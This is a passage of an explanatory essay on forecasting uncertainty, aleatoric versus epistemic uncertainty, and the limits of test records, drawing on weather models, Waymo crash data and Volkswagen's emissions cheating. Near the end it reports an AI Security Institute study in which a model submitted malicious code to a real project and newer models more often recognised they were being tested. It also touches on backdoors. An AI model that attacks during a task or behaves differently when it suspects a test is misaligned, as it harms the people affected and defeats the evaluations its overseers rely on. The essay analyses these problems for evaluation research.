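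Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possibilities. They tested two of Google's neural models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Three days ahead, the neural models' probabilities for a record also had a mean squared error 24% and 21% lower, respectively, than those of the physics-based ensemble.

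A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, which means that many of the misses came from a bias forecasters can correct. The neural ensembles still gave better probabilities than the corrected physics-based ensemble. The study covers one year and one variable, and uses an older version of ECMWF's ensemble. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic neural models.

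The comparison also depends on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used two reconstructions of the weather in 2022, both produced with ECMWF's own model. One contains 622,799 local heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The neural models clearly performed better when tested against one reconstruction, but the results were mixed against the other. They also performed better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. This illustrates Oreskes and colleagues' point that data contain assumptions, but it also shows that more direct observations can help resolve such disagreements.

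Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of where storms would go in 2025. WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms. But it underestimated the strongest winds more than the physics-based ensemble did. Its winds resembled those in the older reconstruction it first trained on, which are known to be too weak.

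Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that another Google model, WeatherNext Cyclone, can give an extra day of warning. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), describes an independent test by a University at Albany team on 385 storms, in which the model beat the US government's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days. However, the model tended to underestimate how strong storms could become, and it predicted too narrow a range of possible outcomes.

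None of these tests controls what was in the models' training data. A local heat record in one country may resemble past heatwaves elsewhere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, an earlier neural model, without any samples that contained cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5. They then tested these versions on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from these versions showed the storm weakening at first and kept its central pressure above 980 hPa for five days, although a Category 5 storm falls below 970 hPa in these data. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecasts were unreliable.

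Other versions were trained with the same amount of data removed at random but with the strong storms kept, and they did fairly well, so the failure was due to the missing storms and not to having less data. Versions trained on strong storms from only one of the two main ocean basins could forecast some in the other, so the networks can transfer what they learn between places where storms work in the same way. These experiments are the best controlled of the three sets, but FourCastNet is older than the ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested, and nobody has shown that those ensembles would fail in the same way.

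### Link uncertainty

If opaque models can beat clear ones at forecasting, opacity may also matter less than people think for understanding the world. The philosopher Emily Sullivan defends this view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", rather than complexity, usually limits the understanding we get from a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

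In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of counters on a checkerboard move whenever too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produces separate districts. The rule is easy to follow, but using it to explain segregation in a real city requires evidence that people there move for similar reasons.

Sullivan contrasts two opaque networks. One classifies photographs of skin lesions, and doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer. The other guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Its developers linked the result to a theory about prenatal hormones, but the network might have used grooming or the style of the photograph. The networks are equally opaque, so the difference in what we can learn from them must come from evidence outside them.

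Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), that this depends on what "understanding" means. If it means something weak, such as knowing that appearance and disease are related, Sullivan is right, but the claim is modest. If it means being able to explain why something happens, people also have to understand the network. The weather models support this objection. Their link to the weather is among the best tested for any neural network, but a correct forecast of a storm's path doesn't explain why the storm turned.

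Opacity can also make link uncertainty harder to reduce. If we don't know whether a network uses faces or hairstyles, we don't know which link needs evidence. Researchers can sometimes work around this problem without reading the weights. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a likely reason for the models' accuracy by changing the training data, and Sun and colleagues found a weakness in the same way.

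The evidence for a link also covers only the conditions in which people have tested it. On everyday weather, the versions of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as those trained with them. A forecaster comparing only those scores would have had no reason to prefer either before a Category 5 storm arrived.

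## Which uncertainty more data can remove

The versions of FourCastNet that failed on Category 5 storms had as much training data as versions that did fairly well. They lacked only data on strong cyclones. So whether more data reduces an uncertainty depends on which data people collect. Describing an uncertainty as "irreducible" is incomplete without naming the data that can't reduce it.

### Two coins

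Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss, and a record of a million earlier tosses wouldn't improve that forecast. Uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the process behind the outcome is called aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, "dice". Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for "knowledge", comes from not knowing the process. Someone who doesn't know whether the coin is fair can reduce this uncertainty by tossing it many times. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) points out that the two kinds combine in the uncertainty about a single toss. They nearly always combine outside textbooks, because people very rarely know probabilities for certain, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes.

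A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an event with probability p, it is

h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 10% or 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain.

Suppose someone draws a coin from a box in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. Let J be the kind of coin, Y the next toss and D the tosses so far. The standard decomposition is

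H(Y | D) = E[H(Y | J, D)] + I(J; Y | D).

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next toss, given the tosses so far. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the kind of coin, averaged over the kinds according to their current probabilities. The last term is the mutual information between process and outcome, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is the average amount by which learning the kind of coin would reduce the uncertainty about the toss, and it is zero if every candidate process gives the same forecast.

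Before any tosses, heads has a 50% chance, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic. If the first toss lands heads, the coin is 90% likely to be the kind that favours heads, and the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82%. The total falls to 0.68 bits, of which 0.47 is still aleatoric and 0.21 is epistemic. More tosses bring the epistemic part towards zero but don't change the aleatoric part.

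The distinction also affects how risks combine. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row about 0.1% of the time. A coin from the box also has a 50% chance of heads on its first toss, but it lands heads ten times in a row about 17% of the time, because all ten tosses share its unknown bias. Ten brakes from a factory with an unknown defect rate are dependent in the same way. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) warns that engineers can miss this kind of dependence if they treat epistemic uncertainty as chance.

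The formula needs a list of candidate processes and a starting probability for each. The box supplies both, but experts may never agree on such probabilities for, say, a nuclear waste repository. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* calls such cases by their usual name, deep uncertainty.

### How chance becomes ignorance

According to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, engineers call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (or aleatoric) if they don't. The label therefore depends on the model and on what the modeller plans to do.

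Suppose a table records stops from 20 m/s, half on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and half on a wet one with μ = 0.4. If it lists only speed and distance, the next stop is equally likely to take 29 m or 51 m, and a million more rows won't improve the forecast. In a model with speed as its only input, this uncertainty is aleatoric. Adding a column for the state of the road removes it completely. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which whether a house sells within a month is largely random given only its price and floor area, but adding its location explains much of the difference.

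A new column also adds unknowns, because the modeller now has to estimate μ separately for wet and dry roads, each from half the stops. Some of the uncertainty that looked like chance is now ignorance of these two values. *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) describes the same shift in earthquake engineering, where it occurs as prediction methods become more sophisticated.

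Some engineers still define aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, write that it stays the same however much data people collect. This is compatible with Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view as long as the list of measured variables stays fixed. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a structure's strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a normal distribution. The load then has a 0.27% probability of exceeding the strength, which would make the structure fail. If the average strength could be anything from 45 to 55, the probability of failure would range from about 1% (at 45) to 0.06% (at 55). Testing more samples narrows that range but doesn't make the material less variable.

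More data also can't remove error caused by the shape of the model. Suppose a modeller fits a straight line to stopping distances on a dry road, at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 30 m/s. Even with unlimited data, the best line is about 11 m short of the braking formula at 30 m/s. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, report that researchers disagree about how to classify such an error. Some call it aleatoric because no data can reduce it within the chosen class of models, while others reject that label because a curve would remove the error.

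Kirchhof and colleagues add a case in which a system can get more data during use. A chatbot asked when the first Harry Potter film came out can't know the answer if the release date varies by country and the user hasn't named one. More training wouldn't supply the missing country, but the chatbot can ask for it. Whether the uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on whether the system may ask questions.

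### Several quantities under two names

Even with a fixed model, researchers use the two words for different quantities. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find four meanings of "aleatoric" in an influential line of machine-learning papers:

- the uncertainty left in the model's predictions after unlimited data
- the randomness in the process that generates the training data
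- the randomness in the data used to evaluate the model
- the average in the decomposition, calculated from the model's current probabilities

The average in the decomposition can differ widely from the real randomness of the coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner considers only the two biased kinds. The average is 0.47 bits however many tosses the learner sees, while the real randomness is 1 bit.

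The same papers use "epistemic" with three meanings: the reduction in predictive uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, uncertainty about the model's parameters, and mutual information. The earlier example of a road that is either level or sloping with slightly more grip shows how the first two differ. Downhill stops leave the road's slope and grip uncertain, but more data would not reduce a downhill driver's uncertainty about stopping distance, because both models predict the same distance.

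Kirchhof and colleagues describe a disagreement about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how much the predictions of the remaining candidates differ, but close to its minimum if it is measured by how many candidates remain, because the learner has ruled out every other bias.

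Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. The reducible uncertainty is the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after unlimited data. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for gathering data. The policy stops mattering only under strict conditions, such as when the data densely cover the whole range of inputs and the model's assumptions are right.

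### A question the usual data never answer

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows how much the data-gathering policy can matter. In its example, inputs come from two regions, A and B. Each label in region A is a fair coin toss. Every label in region B equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from region A, and the task is to predict the next label in region B.

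Any particular series of n labels from region A has probability 1/2ⁿ, whether J is 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that J is 1 therefore stays at 50%, and the uncertainty about the label in region B stays at 1 bit, however large n is. J determines that label, so the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is zero and the mutual information between the label and J is 1 bit. But a single label from region B reveals J and reduces the uncertainty to zero.

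Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data can remove, and measure it by mutual information. In this example, the whole bit is epistemic by that measure, but more training data removes none of it. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure, and concludes that an uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a set of ways to collect data.

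Let U be the epistemic uncertainty now, U₁ what would remain after unlimited data of the usual kind, and U₂ what would remain if people could also collect data in other ways. Young's three kinds of uncertainty are then:

- **Aleatoric:** the part that remains for someone who knows the true process.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic:** U − U₁, which more of the same data removes.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic:** U₁ − U₂, which only data from elsewhere remove.

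In the example, U and U₁ are both 1 bit and U₂ is zero, so all of the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible. If labels in region B match the hidden bit only 90% of the time, they behave like tosses of a coin from the box. The uncertainty is then 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits mechanism-reducible, and one observation from region B reduces the mechanism-reducible part to 0.21 bits.

Suppose a small share η of the usual data comes from region B, where labels always match the hidden bit. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit until the first case from region B arrives and then drops to zero, so its average after n samples is (1 − η)ⁿ bits. If one case in 1,000 comes from region B, the average is 0.90 bits after 100 samples, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.007 after 5,000. Young proves that the number of samples needed also grows in proportion to 1/η when the labels are noisy. With far fewer than 1/η samples,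 the data give almost no information about the hidden bit.

Young argues that researchers' methods rely on the literal definition, even though few researchers would defend it. Most would say that some data, somewhere, could reduce epistemic uncertainty. Yet some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and some researchers validate a measure of it by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. Both practices fail on mechanism-reducible uncertainty.

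### Dry roads and ice

If the question is how far a car slides on ice, records of stops on dry roads are like the data from region A. Suppose μ on a dry road varies from stop to stop with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging 100 stops gives a standard error of 0.005, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.0005. But we can't tell from these stops whether μ on ice is 0.05 or 0.15. At 20 m/s, the car would slide 408 m if it is 0.05 and 136 m if it is 0.15. A few test stops on a frozen lake would narrow this range.

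| Unknown | Data that would reduce it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Average grip on the dry road | More dry stops | Sample-reducible |
| Average grip on ice | Stops on ice | Mechanism-reducible |
| Variation between stops on the same ice | Neither, unless someone measures its cause | Aleatoric in this model |

The uncertainty about whether the earlier road slopes is also mechanism-reducible, since it takes a stop in the other direction to settle it.

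Young's example assumes that nothing known connects the two regions, but an explicit rule can connect them. In the braking formula, the same μ applies at every speed, so stops at 10 m/s also provide information about stops at 30 m/s on that road. A neural network without this built-in relation might need data at 30 m/s. The formula's reliability depends on the assumption that μ doesn't change with speed, which needs validating. The formula also doesn't relate μ on a dry road to μ on ice.

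More ordinary data can even increase the epistemic term. One theory might predict that cars stop in the same distance on ice as on a dry road, and another that they need about seven times that distance. Without knowing the dry distance, we would learn little about which theory is right from a slide of 100 m on ice. Once dry stops have established a distance of 29 m, the theories predict 29 m and 204 m on ice, so knowing the right theory would reduce the uncertainty about the next icy stop far more. Young proves that this happens in a continuous version of the two-region example. In a simulation of that version, the mutual information rose by about 25% as the number of ordinary observations grew from 2 to 32.

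### When an ensemble agrees

People often estimate a network's epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Heiss and colleagues compare these networks to doctors. If every doctor is unsure of the diagnosis, the uncertainty looks aleatoric, and if they give confident but contradictory diagnoses, it looks epistemic. The usual measure of disagreement between the networks is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

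For the noisy version of Young's example, half the members of a good ensemble would give the label 1 a 10% chance and the other half would give it a 90% chance. The average prediction would be 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The disagreement would therefore be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, which equals the epistemic uncertainty. But a single network minimizes its expected error by predicting 50%, so training moves every member towards 50% and the disagreement disappears.

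Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. In each training task, a network received 12 coin flips from region A and predicted a label in region B, with a new hidden bit for each task. Disagreement among the networks fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits. The networks' forecast of 50% was correct, so checking whether such events happen half the time would reveal no error. But someone relying on the ensemble's disagreement would wrongly attribute all the uncertainty to chance and see no reason to collect data from region B.

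Ensembles trained once on a fixed dataset have a different problem. How much their predictions vary on cases missing from the data can depend only on how the programmer set the parameters' starting values. Take a model with two parameters, the stopping distances from 20 m/s on a dry road and on ice. Training changes only parameters that affect the error on recorded stops. If every recorded stop was on a dry road, the dry parameter moves to 29 m and the icy one stays at its random starting value. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 1 m around zero, nearly all members predict that a car on ice stops within about 2 m. If the standard deviation is 100 m, their predictions vary widely.

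Young proves a general version of this result for linear models with more parameters than observations. In a test with 60 parameters and 20 observations, the formula predicted the variance between 256 trained models with a median error of 1.9%. Deep networks are more complicated, but Heiss and colleagues note that disagreement between trained networks also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which people usually choose for other reasons.

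An ensemble's estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not measure different things. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which the two estimates from the same method had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999.

Ensembles can still be useful because their members typically disagree more on inputs far from the training data, so strong disagreement is a reason to investigate. Agreement is still poor evidence that no important data are missing. Heiss and colleagues improved the predictions of text classifiers by using held-out data to rescale the two kinds of uncertainty separately. But if the held-out stops are all on dry roads too, we can't use them to work out how much to rescale the uncertainty about ice.

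### What no data could remove

Even for a fair coin, whether the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what is measured. A tossed coin obeys Newton's laws, so we could predict how it will land if a camera measured its speed and spin accurately enough. Many chaotic systems are also predictable in principle, although predicting them requires ever more precise measurements.

Radioactive decay may involve uncertainty that no data can remove. An atom of caesium-137 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 30 years. More experiments can measure that period more precisely, but in standard quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom beforehand determines when it will decay. In Bohmian mechanics, a rival interpretation, each decay has a hidden cause, but nobody could measure it well enough to predict when the atom will decay.

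Most uncertainty that people call irreducible remains for practical reasons. Sometimes the data are too expensive to collect. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a teaching page for engineers, gives the example of a river whose width someone has measured at only a few places. More measurements would reduce the uncertainty, but at some point it makes more sense to describe what remains with a probability distribution. In other cases, the measurement would destroy the thing being studied. Predicting an earthquake exactly might require knowing the stress at every point along a fault, and nobody could measure that without taking the fault apart.

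Some data would be unethical to collect. The most direct test of whether an automatic brake stops in time for a child on an icy road would be to send children into the road. Engineers use dummies instead, so they remain uncertain whether the car's sensors would respond to a child as they do to a dummy. More tests with the same dummy can't remove that uncertainty, but recordings of real children at a safe distance from the car could help.

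Evidence can also disappear. R's dataset of 50 stops from the 1920s does not record how much grip the roads had. The grip was already fixed by the time the cars had stopped, and a friction test that afternoon could have measured it. Unless another record survives, no data that people can still collect will remove this uncertainty, so it is now part of U₂ even though it is epistemic.

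## How far a record of tests can replace understanding

A record of how often people have used a system and how often it has failed is also data. Few passengers know how an aircraft's software works, but they board because flights nearly always end safely. Some philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers argue that a good enough record makes it unnecessary to understand the system.

### The case for relying on performance

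No human can check every step of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso gives us reason to expect another only if the machine that made it is reliable.

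Scientists still need reasons for calling a simulation reliable. In their account of computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek give four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In one of their examples, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one following individual people and the other following travel between regions, agreed closely on when it would peak. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the simulations hadn't shared starting conditions. Computational reliabilism doesn't imply that a track record is enough by itself, because it is only one of the four sources, and verification usually requires access to the program.

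The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials showed they were wrong. About half the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work. London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation.

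In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that interpretability is not necessary for trust, since doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and not sufficient, since programmers who have read a complicated program still test it. In Shen's account, trusting a model means expecting it to do a stated task well on stated inputs, and anyone who can run the model at will can measure how well it does. Shen also cites an experiment in which people trusted transparent models too much and were worse at correcting the models' mistakes.

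Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that regulators have concentrated too much on explanations. They propose mandatory validation before and after a system goes into use, with independent bodies evaluating high-risk systems. They say validation must not be used to excuse opacity where explanations can reasonably be given, and they leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

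A clean record is good evidence about future use if three things are true:

- The tests resemble the use.
- There are enough tests for the failure rate that someone wants to claim.
- The system and its surroundings stay the same between test and use.

Drugs meet the last condition unusually well, because next year's aspirin tablets will contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial. But software and the conditions in which it is used can change from week to week.

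### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, so we can rule out values of p that make it too improbable. At 95% confidence, we rule out every p for which the probability of a clean run is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies

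(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to a system with ten million uses a day.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
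| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. But someone with only 10,000 clean tests can't tell a perfect system from one that fails 3,000 times a day.

The same rule applies to side effects. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the drug could still cause it in 1 patient in 1,000, or 1,000 people among a million users. Trials can establish that a drug works long before they can rule out a rare harm, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. The analogy with medicine supports relying on a test record more for common outcomes than for rare ones.

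A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Dependence between tests can matter more. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each in 100 wordings, and the system gets either all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong. Then there are effectively only 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

### Very low failure rates

Aircraft designers aim for a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. By the rule of three, showing this from a test record alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and engineers couldn't change the software during that time without putting the evidence in doubt.

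Two papers drew attention to this problem in 1993. In one of them, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also examined a popular way around it, having separate teams write several versions of a program. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Confirming that versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the low rate directly.

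Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability that the next s hours will also be free of failures is

t/(t + s).

After one year without a failure, this estimate gives a 50% chance of a second such year and a 9% chance of ten more. A record by itself supports confident forecasts only over periods much shorter than the record, and longer forecasts need another kind of evidence.

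### Waymo's driverless miles

Driverless cars show how much a very long record can establish. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the rule of three to deaths on the road. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, the cars would have to cover

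3/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also worked out what it would take to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. That requires about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has almost reached the smaller figure. The distances it lists for its five main areas total 271 million miles through the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That means about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

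Crashes that cause a serious injury or a death are rarer, but the evidence on them is also strong. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. With 3 events, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is about 7.8. If the human figure is right, the reduction would still be 87% at that limit.

Independent researchers also found fewer crashes, over a shorter distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But in Austin, the fourth city, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*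 (2026).

Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and the record supports much less about deaths alone. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had none, the upper 95% confidence limit on their death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. A single death would raise the limit to 1.75. Even a record without deaths could not show how much safer the cars are, because cars only twice as safe as human drivers would have a 23% chance of covering this distance without one.

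The large fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. But unlike a count of deaths, this inference relies on an assumption about how crashes work, namely that Waymo's few serious crashes aren't unusually deadly.

### A hazard that hardly affects the average

Waymo's record also covers only the conditions in which its cars have driven. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared the cars with human crash rates on surface streets, so it gave no benchmark for freeways.

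On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

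Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and reported more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones in June. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, but the department found that the earlier corrections had not solved the problem.

These events are compatible with Waymo's excellent injury figures. Nobody was hurt in them, so they didn't add to the number of injury crashes. Even if injuries were 1,000 times as frequent in freeway closures as elsewhere, and one mile in 100,000 ran through a closure, the overall injury rate would rise by only 1%, and nobody would notice the danger from the average. The department didn't need to wait for a statistically reliable number of injured workers, because anyone who knows why roads are closed can see that a car shouldn't drive into a closure.

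Waymo will also need a new record to show that a correction works. To show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, they would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. Another 270 million miles on ordinary streets wouldn't count toward that total. Waymo can stage closures on a test track or in simulation, but then it has to show that they resemble real ones.

### What a single try leaves out

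Tests of AI models can differ from use even when the questions are the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model was right on repeated tries and on close variants.

Two very different models can score 97% on single tries. One always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the rest right, so it would still score 97% if it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, so its score would fall to 86% (0.97⁵). The leading models' fall to 86% therefore means that their mistakes are spread over many more questions than one run would suggest.

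The better model depends on the use. Someone who asks one question and can check the answer cares mainly about the first score. An agent that has to get 100 steps right in a row, with a 3% chance of error at each, succeeds only about 5% of the time. The exam's error rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues based the questions on ones that some model had already got wrong. This makes the exam good for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating how often users will encounter them.

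A test can also measure the wrong thing, as Rich Caruana and colleagues found when they compared models that predict deaths from pneumonia. A neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This matched the hospitals' records, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would deny asthma patients the care that had kept them alive. Caruana's team preferred a somewhat less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct.

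London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual treatment, which is what its data recorded. In London's view, doctors should use it only for decisions it has been tested on. That would prevent the harm, but only if somebody notices that predicting who dies after the usual treatment is different from predicting who needs treatment. More tests on the same records wouldn't reveal the difference. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk has an immediate reason to ask why.

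### Systems that recognise a test

A system can pass a test because something about the test changes its behaviour. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Measurements on real roads had exposed the discrepancy, while more laboratory tests would have added passes to the cars' record without revealing it.

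Language models can behave differently in tests even if nobody deliberately programmed them to. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with several models, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested.

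The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models behave better, that they recognise tests better, or both. Suppose a model attacks in 2% of test runs. If recognising a test makes no difference, we should expect about 2% in similar real situations. If the model recognises the test in 80% of runs and never attacks in those, all its attacks come from the other 20%, and it attacks in 10% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test. We can't tell which case we're in from the attack rate alone, however many tests we run.

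Researchers can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make tests more realistic or change the cues that suggest a test. When the institute told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model's attack rate didn't fall, which is some evidence that the attacks didn't depend on believing the target was fictional. Yet when the institute asked the same model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Asking the model for its judgement would therefore have been a poor test of what it does as an agent.

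Shen's argument doesn't rule out a model that behaves differently in tests. Shen treats an AI system as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, once the input includes any random numbers. Such a model can still fit that description, because signs of a test are part of the input. Being able to run the model on any input is enough in principle, but in practice the tester also has to know which inputs matter and be able to produce them. A planted backdoor is the extreme case, since testing can't find it efficiently without the key.

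### Changes after the test

The systems people use are also increasingly unlike fixed functions. A company may replace the model behind a chatbot, change its instructions or connect it to new tools, all under the same product name. An agent may keep notes from earlier tasks, so it starts its thousandth task with different information than it had for its first. Each of these changes can alter the failure rate.

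Most updates leave most of a system's behaviour unchanged, so the old test record usually keeps some value, although in the worst case every change makes it worthless. Engineers can't tell from the record alone which behaviour an update has left unchanged. They can keep relying on a car's earlier test miles if they know that a change affects only how its screen displays the route. If they retrain the network that detects obstacles, they need to repeat many tests. To decide how much of the record still applies, they need to know how the parts of the system are connected, and a large neural network has few clear boundaries between parts.

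A system's success can also change the conditions it is used in. Drivers who have watched an automatic brake work for years may pay less attention. Attackers search for inputs that make the system fail and then use them repeatedly, so a failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary requests can become common within days. The rule of three can't bound the rate of such failures, because it applies only when future uses come from the same source as the tests.

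### Getting more out of a moderate record

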